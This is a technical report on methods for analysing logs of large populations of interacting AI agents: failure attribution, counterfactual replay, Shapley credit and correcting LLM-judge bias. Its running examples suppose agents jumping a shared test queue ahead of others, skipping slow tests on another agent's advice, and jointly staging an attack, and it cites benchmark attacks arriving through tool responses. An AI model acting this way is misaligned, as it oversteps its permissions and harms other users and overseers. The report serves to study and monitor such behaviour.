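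In one example, Transluce wanted to know why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Transluce advises having the agent select the tasks where the newer model did worse, compare a failed run with successful runs on the same task, and then check whether avoiding the mistake made a difference in the successful runs. Without this comparison, clustering the failures would give a list of common mistakes, some of which might be just as common in the successful runs.

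In the queue example, an analysis agent with access to an event table could start by listing the actions on shared objects that fewer than ten agents performed. The results would include all five queue-editing agents, because the query doesn't depend on a summary. They would also include many rare but harmless actions, so a reading step could then examine the relevant part of each log to determine what the agent was trying to do. This would find the agent that both summary prompts missed, provided that the log recorded the edits and the analysis agent thought of running such a query.

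Docent's plans are best suited to separate transcripts, since each row produces one reading. But a row can also contain ordinary text, so the workaround for Scout, assembling each conversation from the event table, should work for Docent too.

Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, but Transluce warns that a step can cite only what it received directly. If the combining step received 100 summaries, it can cite the summary of agent 37's transcript, but not the message in which agent 37 edited the queue. A reader has to follow the plan back through the earlier steps to find that message. For important claims, it seems worth adding a final reading step that checks the report against the original passages. This will catch claims that go beyond the evidence, but it won't recover anything the summaries left out, because no claim in the report will point to it.

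An analysis agent may also choose a poor query or misread a result, so its plan deserves as much scrutiny as its report. Because the agent chooses its own queries, two runs on the same logs may make different queries and notice different things. A fixed procedure is more predictable in what it misses, which makes it better for comparing populations.

### From a pattern to a codebook entry

A discovered pattern is a lead. To find out how common it is, the analyst has to define it well enough for a judge to recognise it elsewhere. For the queue, a codebook entry might be:

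- Answer "yes" if the agent changes the queue so that one of its own tests runs before a test that another agent submitted earlier.
- Answer "no" if it only cancels or resubmits its own tests, or if the other agent agreed to the change.
- Answer "unclear" if the log does not show whose tests moved.

Transluce similarly separates exploring data to discover a behaviour from refining a judge to measure it. Docent can also turn the names of discovered clusters into the permitted labels for the next reading step. This is a convenient way to complete the description of one dataset. For example, an analyst who had worked only from clusters might find the fifth queue-editing agent by applying the new label to all 1,000 agents. But relabelling the same dataset doesn't test whether the pattern is real or measure how often it occurs in general.

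When an analyst writes a definition with particular cases in view, a judge's success in finding those cases does not show that it can find others. Other agents may jump a queue by different means, for instance by submitting the same test 50 times, and the definition may not cover them.

The other reason is that the pattern attracted attention because it was unusually common or striking in this run. Suppose an agent might show any of 200 unusual habits, and each occurs independently in 2 agents out of 1,000 on average. In any one run, about ten of the habits will appear in five or more agents by chance. An analyst who notices one of these will report a rate of at least 0.5%, but a fresh run would show the true rate of 0.2% on average. This effect grows with the number of clusters an analyst looks through, and an analysis agent can look through a great many.

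The analyst should therefore fix the definition first and then apply it to data that played no part in the discovery. If the agents were independent, setting aside half of the transcripts before exploring the rest would be enough. In an interacting population, agents that edit the queue in the held-out half may have copied an agent in the other half. The held-out half can still be used to measure the judge's errors, but finding out whether the behaviour recurs requires a replicate run.

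It is also better to report results run by run than to pool them. If four fresh populations of 1,000 agents contained 0, 0, 6 and 0 queue-editing agents, the separate counts would suggest that queue editing usually doesn't start, but may spread once it does. Pooling them into a single rate of 0.15% would hide this pattern and suggest a small, steady risk for every agent.

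## Tracing an outcome to particular agents and messages

Fresh runs can show that a behaviour spreads once it starts, but not which agent or message started it. Suppose agent A posts "Skip the slow tests, they always pass", and agent B then skips them. An analyst could make three claims about this, each harder to establish than the one before:

- B read the message. The log has to show that B opened it or that the software put it in B's prompt.
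- B acted in line with the message. The log has to show that B skipped the slow tests afterwards.
- B would have acted otherwise without the message. The log can't settle this, because it records only what happened with the message present.

B may have been short of time and about to skip the tests anyway. If B wrote that it was following A's advice, that is some evidence of influence, but B could also have been justifying a choice it had already made.

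Counting how often a message precedes an outcome doesn't show whether the message caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined how malicious instructions reached the agents in a large safety benchmark. Of the attacks that succeeded, 84.9% had arrived in a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way, so the first figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design. Similarly, in a population that communicates mainly through one message board, most bad decisions will follow a message on the board, whether or not the board influenced them.

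### Three ways to read for the decisive error

Most research on this problem concerns failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task along with a benchmark called Who&When. The goal is to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that earlier steps stay the same and later ones adjust to the correction.

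This definition is counterfactual, but the usual method is to have an LLM judge read the log and decide. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing so. The judge can read the whole log at once and name the step where the decisive error occurred. It can go through the log step by step, with all earlier steps in view, and stop when it thinks it has reached that error. Or it can repeatedly halve the log, each time keeping the half it thinks contains the error, until one step is left.

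For a log of 1,000 steps with 500 tokens each, the reading comes to:

| Method | Calls to the judge | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 0.5 million |
| Step by step, to the end | 1,000 | 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000), or about 250 million |
| Halving, with each half read alone | About 10 | 0.5 million + 0.25 million + …, or about 1 million |

A step-by-step judge that stops at step 500 reads about 63 million tokens, and it has to judge each step without knowing what came of it. Repeatedly halving the log to find the error uses far fewer tokens, but the judge cannot go back after choosing the wrong half. If each choice has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 35%. A judge that reads only one half may also miss that a wrong number in it came from the other half.

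### Who&When and the results of 2026

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts 126 runs by automatically assembled teams and 58 by Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles. The best accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

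*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what appear to be the highest scores on the same benchmark in 2026. It also reruns the three original methods, using the same three recent models for every method. The ranges below cover those three models.

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 59.2–60.9% |
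| Halving | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

DeFA first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and spread to, and has a judge choose among the candidates. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The table was correct, but the agent at step 16 had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators had.

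When all methods used the same model, DeFA named the exact step more often than the strongest of seven other methods, by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points, so better models can't explain all of the improvement. The advantage is much smaller if a step close to the right one is good enough. With one of the three models, reading everything at once came within three steps more often than DeFA did. An analyst who plans to read the surrounding messages anyway may therefore gain little from the more elaborate method.

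Tracing where information went seems to help most when the judge also checks how each agent used it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that correctly named Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried into the final answer. A dependency graph would connect these steps without showing where the error began. In the paper's tests, adding the graph alone gave mixed results, but also checking whether agents had used their sources faithfully raised step accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points.

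The judge is also more accurate when it is given what the agents had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with each agent's full inputs, which Who&When leaves out. With the complete record, their best method that didn't rerun anything identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. This is a strong reason to log what each agent in a population reads as well as what it writes.

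### Whether the benchmarks have the right answers

The people who label these failures often disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every faulty step in 289 runs differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another considers it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that judges score badly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since judges also improve when they get the agents' inputs.

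Definitions of which agent is at fault also differ. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. A definition based only on the earliest correctable error would blame the agent that invented the fact. An analyst has to choose one of these rules before counting how often each agent was at fault.

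Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and then inserted an error, producing 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the cases where the error turned success into failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) inserted faults into successful runs too, corrected steps in failed ones, and used the results to train a small model to find errors. The model outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

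Inserted errors may be much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that ranks steps by the words and word fragments they contain. It found the step with the error in 90.9% of the text-only failures in *Who&When Pro*, where the errors were inserted, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. Part of the gap comes from length, since the runs with inserted errors average about six candidate steps and the natural ones about 27. The program may also be recognising how inserted errors are phrased, because it compares only wording.

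Datasets also differ in where the errors occur. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, while those in the 486 failures of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) often come in the middle or later. A method that stops at the first suspicious step would look better on early errors.

All of this evidence comes from groups far smaller than the populations this report covers. Chen et al. and In et al. both define a run as a sequence in which exactly one agent acts at a time, but in a large population hundreds of agents may act at once and never finish a common task. Judges are therefore best used there to produce a shortlist of suspects.

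### Rerunning without a message or an agent

To test a suspect, an analyst can rerun the population with one thing changed, a method called counterfactual replay. For A's message about the slow tests, the steps would be:

1. Restore the population to its state just before anyone read the message, including the shared files and what each agent remembers.
2. Continue from there several times without changing anything.
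3. Continue several more times with the message removed.
4. Compare how often agents skip the slow tests.

The unchanged runs in step 2 are essential. If B skips the tests in seven of ten reruns with the message and six of ten without it, the message probably made little difference, even though B read it and did what it recommended.

Deleting a message also shortens B's prompt, which might itself affect B's behaviour. One of the tests Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend is therefore to replace the message with a neutral one of the same length. Another keeps the words and changes the apparent sender. They cite an experiment in which models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. In a population, the same test could show whether agents followed a coordinator because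 of its instructions or because of its position.

The rerun's starting point matters because a message can affect more than the agents that read it. If B has already changed a shared file, deleting the message from B's history leaves the changed file in place, and the rerun measures only the effect of B still seeing the message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention a test, ChainSWE, in which agents solved 58.9% of software bugs when the code was reset to a correct version before each one, but 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. To capture effects that persist in shared files, the rerun has to start before the message and let every agent react again.

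Replacing an agent is similar, but what this tests depends on the replacement. Using a fresh copy of the same model tests whether the agent's history mattered, and using a different model tests whether the choice of model did. Removing the agent without replacing it also leaves the others with more work, which could change the outcome for reasons unrelated to the agent's influence.

### Chance and the number of runs

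Two reruns from the same point can end differently even if nothing is changed, because models generate text partly at random. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the outputs of commercially hosted models vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness.

A single rerun can make an irrelevant step look decisive, because a failed run sometimes succeeds when it is simply tried again. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose several corrections to a step, reruns what follows each one, and holds the step responsible if any rerun succeeds. Suppose a failed run would succeed by chance 20% of the time. With five useless corrections, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so most irrelevant steps would be held responsible.

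Testing 1,000 candidate messages with ten repeats each takes 10,000 runs, and each run must include every affected agent. Even then, ten repeats reveal only large effects. If an outcome occurs in seven of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 40% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, an analyst needs about 93 runs with the message and 93 without. Testing 1,000 messages at the usual 5% significance level would also produce up to about 50 false positives.

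It is usually better to narrow the candidates to about ten with a judge and the interaction graph. Testing ten candidates takes 1,023 runs, with 93 reruns for each candidate and 93 unchanged runs for comparison. But replay can't find a cause that isn't on the shortlist, which may be why it helped Chen and colleagues only modestly. It raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means about seven more of the 220 failures were traced to the correct step.

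Shah's method keeps everything before a step unchanged, has the same model make the decision at that step again, and continues the run from there, many times over, so nobody has to write a correction. Redoing an early step also means redoing all the later ones, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redoing the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would. If a customer-service agent wrongly decides to issue a refund and issues it one step later, this rule selects the decision, because the agent was already committed by the time it made the payment. So far, Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as payments.

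The restored state can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed always agreed. Yet they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the fault. Nobody has measured how much such a fault affects agents driven by a model, but comparing the unchanged reruns with the original run is an easy precaution.

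### Sharing credit among agents

Removing agents one at a time gives misleading results when they act jointly. If an attack needs both agent A's password and agent B's program, removing either agent prevents it, so each seems to deserve full credit.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by considering every possible coalition, meaning every subset of the agents. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the outcome when the agents in coalition *S* behave as they originally did and neutral substitutes replace the others. Agent *i*'s contribution to a coalition is

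*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

The Shapley value of agent *i* is its average contribution over all possible orders of the agents, where *S* is the set of agents ahead of *i* in each order. The values add up to the probability of the outcome with all the original agents minus the probability with none of them.

With only A and B, there are two orders. If the attack needs both agents, the second completes it and gets all the credit, whereas if either could have carried it out alone, the first gets all the credit. Each agent averages 0.5 in both cases.

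| | Attack needs both agents | Either agent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability if A alone is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in probability if B alone is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although stopping one agent would prevent the attack in one case and have no effect in the other. An analyst who wants to prevent a recurrence should therefore report the Shapley values together with the effect of removing each agent individually.

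The values can be calculated exactly only for small groups, because *n* agents form 2ⁿ coalitions. Twenty agents form over a million, and for 1,200 agents the number has 362 digits. Analysts therefore sample random orders of the agents. For each order, they start with substitutes for everyone, restore the original agents one by one, and record how the outcome changes each time. For 20 agents, one order takes 21 runs and 200 orders take 4,200, with a standard error of at most about 0.07 for each agent. For 1,200 agents, 200 orders would take 240,200 runs of the whole population. Dividing the agents into ten teams and treating each team as one unit would reduce this to 2,200 runs, but the result would not show which agents mattered within a team.

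Shah uses the same sampling for the steps of a single run. In an artificial case that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The scores summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. Shah reruns each coalition every time it comes up, because reusing an earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

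### When removing any one agent changes nothing

Redundant causes are likely to be common in large populations. If five agents post the same shortcut and 40 others adopt it, removing any one of the five posts changes nothing, so testing the posts one at a time would identify none of them as a cause. *CausalFlow* draws on the work of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation covers such cases by considering whether an event would matter if some other circumstances were different. But the test in *CausalFlow* replaces one step at a time, so it would also miss all five posts.

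An analyst can instead remove all five posts together, then restore them one at a time. If the shortcut disappears without the posts and returns when any one of them is restored, each post was sufficient and none was necessary. A sensible way to find such sets is to group messages by content before testing, using the text comparisons that also detect copies.

A post can also be redundant because another agent would soon have made a similar one. A's post may have started agents using the shortcut at noon, but if A had stayed silent, another agent might have posted the same idea at 12:10. Whether A made a difference then depends on which outcome the analyst chose. A's post affected how many agents were using the shortcut at 12:05, but probably not how many were using it by evening.

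Agents sometimes reach the same outcome independently because they share a model and a prompt. This may be why 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. Running 30 agents that can't see one another would test this. If about 18 still chose the name, communication wasn't needed, and changing the model or the prompt would be more useful than looking for the agent that started it.

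Other outcomes depend on how many agents act in the same way. Suppose a queue shared by 1,200 identical agents fails once 300 of them poll it too often, and 400 do so. An analyst would have to stop 101 of those 400 to prevent the failure. If all 1,200 were equally likely to poll too often, their Shapley values would be equal, at no more than 1/1,200 each. Those values would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone fix the queue. It would be more useful to report that the queue fails at 300 agents and to test a change that affects every agent, such as a limit on how often each may poll.

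## How far the resulting numbers can be trusted

An analyst who reports that 10% of a population's messages delegate work can be wrong in two ways. The judge may have mislabelled many of the messages, or the run may have been unusual, because agents that influence one another can all drift in the same direction. The analyst can reduce the judge's errors by adding human labels and measure how much populations differ by adding runs, but neither step addresses the other problem.

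### Why an accurate judge can report the wrong rate

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of other items that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a log contains 160,000 messages, of which 10,000 (6.25%) delegate work, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95.

- It flags 8,500 of the 10,000 delegations and misses 1,500.
- It also flags 7,500 of the other 150,000 messages by mistake.
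- It therefore flags 16,000 messages, or 10% of the log.

The reported rate is more than 50% higher than the true rate, and 47% of the flags are false. The judge wrongly flags only 5% of ordinary messages, but ordinary messages outnumber delegations 15 to 1.

Raw accuracy again hides the problem, since this judge labels 94.4% of the messages correctly. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

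κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept its own rate of "yes" answers. The judge labels 10% of messages "yes" and an error-free human labels 6.25% "yes", so *p*ₑ is 0.10 × 0.0625 + 0.90 × 0.9375, or 0.85. Kappa is then (0.944 − 0.85) / 0.15, or about 0.63.

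Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. The table applies the same judge to three different behaviours.

| True rate | Reported rate | Accuracy | Kappa | False flags, as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 6% |
| 6.25% | 10% | 94.4% | 0.63 | 47% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 94.9% | 0.24 | 85% |

As the behaviour becomes rarer, accuracy rises but a larger share of the flags are false. Kappa falls even though the judge is no worse at recognising either kind of message, so kappas for a common behaviour and a rare one aren't comparable. Balanced accuracy stays at 90% in every row because it depends only on sensitivity and specificity. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for evaluating judges. It is a good way to choose between two judges, but on its own it doesn't show that most of the flags in the last row are false.

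### Undoing the judge's errors

An analyst who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the delegation judge, this gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula also shows that this judge overestimates the rate when the true rate is below 25%, reporting 5% even for a log with no delegation, and underestimates it when the true rate is above 25%.

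The difficulty is that sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. A random sample of 500 messages contains only about 31 delegations. If the judge flags 26 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 67% to 93%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

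[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

In this formula, *p* is the reported rate among *n* judged items, θ is the corrected rate, *q*₁ is the judge's sensitivity and *q*₀ is its specificity. People have labelled *m*₁ true cases and *m*₀ other items. If people label 500 randomly chosen items, the corrected rate for the delegation judge has a standard error of about 1.28 percentage points. The rate calculated from those 500 human labels alone has a standard error of 1.08 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but in this case the human labels alone give a more precise estimate.

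Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to be worth using with this correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even for a behaviour that occurs half the time, and 95% for one that occurs 6.25% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another collection of compared answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

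For rare behaviour, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because a small error in it affects nearly every message. Splitting 500 labels evenly between delegations and other messages would raise the standard error to 1.62 points. The best split is about 49 delegations and 451 other messages, which gives a standard error of about 1.27 points, hardly better than a random sample.

The formula becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. This quantity, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a low *J* also makes it risky to measure a judge's errors on one model and apply the correction to another. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it marked answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when it marked answers by Gemma 3. Fiedler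 also found a case in which a shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

An analyst could easily make the same mistake when comparing two agent populations. Suppose delegation is equally common in both, at 6.25%, but the second population writes more tersely and the judge's specificity there is 0.93. The judge's uncorrected rate for the second population is 11.9%. Correcting it with the first population's specificity of 0.95 gives 8.6%, so the second population appears to delegate over a third more than the first. To avoid this, the analyst has to label messages from both populations. If the two estimates of *J* clearly differ, each population needs its own correction. If they don't, a shared correction may be acceptable, although a difference of two points in specificity is easy to miss in a small sample.

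### Prediction-powered inference

There is a way to combine the judge with human labels that doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all records and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random sample:

estimate = judge's rate in the whole log + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

If people find 34 delegations in a random sample of 500 messages and the judge flags 54, the average difference is (34 − 54) / 500, or −4 percentage points. The estimate is then 10% − 4%, or 6%.

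The plain version gives full weight to the judge's labels. A tuned version, often called PPI++, gives them a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the whole log − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0, the analyst ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the plain version. In the example, people found delegation in 6.8% of the sample. The judge flagged 10.8% of the sample and 10% of the whole log, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many delegations. The best λ for this judge is about 0.52, so the tuned estimate is 6.8% + 0.52 × (10% − 10.8%), or 6.4%.

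*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance of each method. The table uses them, assuming 500 random human labels, a true rate of 6.25% and a log so large that the judge's own sampling error is negligible. The second judge is hypothetical and better than the first.

| Method | Standard error, judge with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95 | Standard error, judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.99 |
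|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.08 points | 1.08 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1.28 points | 0.53 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.05 points | 0.50 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.83 points | 0.47 points |

With the weaker judge, the plain method barely improves on human labels alone. The judge mislabels 9,000 messages in a log with 10,000 delegations, so its errors are almost as hard to estimate from a sample as the delegations. Reaching a standard error of 1.08 points would take 468 human labels with the plain method, compared with 500 without a judge. Tuning reduces that to about 290, a worthwhile saving, though perhaps a modest one given that the judge labels the whole log. With the better judge and tuning, 500 human labels give the same precision as about 2,600 without a judge.

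Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the correction by sensitivity and specificity, and that no method of this general kind can beat the tuned version for yes-or-no labels. In practice the gains vary. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested plain prediction-powered inference and a related method, DSL, on four collections of short texts. Both gave more accurate estimates on average than a small set of expert labels alone. DSL usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but its performance was less consistent.

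Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction, because prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates when the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the log. This is a serious risk in log analysis, since the seven-step pipeline by Dubois and colleagues recommends a stratified validation set, which includes enough examples of every label. If half of the labelled messages were delegations, people would say "yes" to 50% of the sample and the judge to 45%. Unweighted prediction-powered inference would add the average difference of 5 points to the judge's estimate, raising it from 10% to 15% and moving it further from the truth. An analyst therefore needs to draw the labelled sample at random or weight each labelled message by the number of messages it represents in the log. A stratified set is still useful for finding out what the judge gets wrong.

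Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If human annotators find 90% of delegations but also mark 2% of other messages as delegations, they will report a rate of 7.5% when the true rate is 6.25%, and calibrating against their labels won't reveal the error. For labels that require judgement, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several annotators who haven't seen the judge's answers. They list how large a validation set should be as an open question.

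Agreement with "human" labels is even less trustworthy when a model supplied some of them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

### Finding systematic bias

A judge's errors matter more if they favour one group of agents over another. A single agreement score can't show this, since it combines random mistakes with consistent ones. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that separates the two. It uses a regression to explain each score by who gave it and what they were scoring. For a judge that labels messages, a simple version would be:

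log-odds of "yes" = baseline + grader + author's model + (grader × author's model) + length

The grader term measures whether the LLM judge answers "yes" more often than people do. The combined term measures whether the judge grades one model's messages differently than other graders do. The length term measures whether long messages get more flags. The analyst fits the regression with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for every term. The same analysis can estimate the difference between two agent populations, so the analyst doesn't have to study the judge separately.

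In one example, several graders disagree so much that Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of graders, is below zero. Agreement is far higher after the researchers remove each grader's average leniency. The graders mostly ranked the answers alike, but some scored more leniently than others, which is much easier to fix than random scoring. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but don't show how biased real judges are.

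Evidence from real judges suggests that many favour their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from models in four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), which chose between pairs of answers. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a smaller or larger model from the same family.

Awuni and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards its own model family by comparing the support that the family's answers received from that judge and from the other three judges. Qwen and Yi had the same bias, about 7.6 points, and the average for all four families was 6.7. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but that comparison also reflects the quality of the answers, and Qwen's were the best and Yi's the worst.

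The bias may be partly due to familiarity. Text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them per token, and controlling for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. If familiarity is a cause, removing names from a log would do little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that hiding which model wrote an answer reduced judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%.

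The four families date from 2024, but newer models show a similar tendency. *CAREBench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 decide whether responses were acceptable in a test of child safety, and found modest leniency towards each judge's own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, checked judges from three families for a similar preference and found none. The 6.7 points also come from choices between two answers, so they don't predict the bias of a judge that applies a codebook to one message at a time.

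Family bias is especially hard to notice in a population of identical agents. If a lenient judge overlooks the same share of every agent's rule-breaking, comparing the agents won't reveal it. The regression can't detect it either, because all the agents use the same model. The analyst needs human labels or a judge from another model family.

The examples in a codebook can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the proportion of "yes" examples shown to a judge that marked answers as right or wrong. A surplus of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by as much as 26.8 points, while a surplus of "no" examples had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation. An analyst who collects vivid cases of a behaviour but no near misses could introduce the same bias.

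Some apparent biases reflect real differences, so not every one should be corrected. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove a preference for length from judgements of summaries, but people also judged the longer summaries to be better, and the adjusted judge identified fewer of the best ones. Delegations in an agent log may well be longer than other messages, so an analyst should check against human labels before removing the effect of length.

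### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges are more accurate than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, and the analyst accepts a flag when at least two of them raise it. If their errors are independent, the panel misses 6% of delegations instead of 15% and wrongly flags 0.7% of other messages instead of 5%. If all three make errors on the same messages, the panel is no more accurate than one judge and costs three times as much.

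Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that shared errors reduce the benefit of a panel. Their panel of four judges matched the human consensus in 57.1% of cases, compared with 42.1% for always choosing the most common answer. Changing which model families were on the panel changed 18.5% of its decisions. The human standard was also far from perfect, since the two annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the items, with a kappa of 0.48.

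An analyst can measure shared errors directly by checking two judges against labels made by people. If each judge misses 15% of 200 human-labelled delegations and their errors are independent, both should miss the same four or five, on average. If both miss the same 20, they share many of their errors, and agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is right.

### Interacting agents are not separate observations

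Even with perfect labels, a standard error that counts every interacting agent as an independent observation is usually too small. The design effect shows how much the dependence matters:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of agents in each population, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two agents from the same population are than two from different ones. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative.

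Even a correlation of 0.05 between agents in the same population can greatly reduce the effective sample size. For a behaviour found in 10% of agents, this correlation means that if one agent shows the behaviour, the probability that another in the same population does too is 14.5% instead of 10%. Ten populations of 100 agents then have a design effect of 5.95, so they provide about as much information as 168 independent agents. One population of 1,000 provides about as much as 20.

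| Design, 1,000 agents in all | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 population of 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 populations of 100 | 503 | 168 | 48 |
| 100 populations of 10 | 917 | 690 | 357 |

Adding agents to a single population soon stops making estimates much more precise, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents. At ρ = 0.05, even a million agents are equivalent to only 20 independent ones. When 10% of 1,000 agents jump a queue, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points if they are independent and 6.8 if they belong to a single population with this correlation.

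The analyst can't calculate ρ from one run, because ρ depends on how much runs differ. A rate of 10% in a single population is consistent with every population settling at 10%, but also with most staying near zero and a few reaching 50%. Comparing agents within the run can't distinguish these possibilities, because the agents all share whatever made that run unusual. The AI Security Institute's HiBayES software can fit models with a separate level for each run, but with one run, the estimated variation between runs would come almost entirely from the analyst's prior assumptions.

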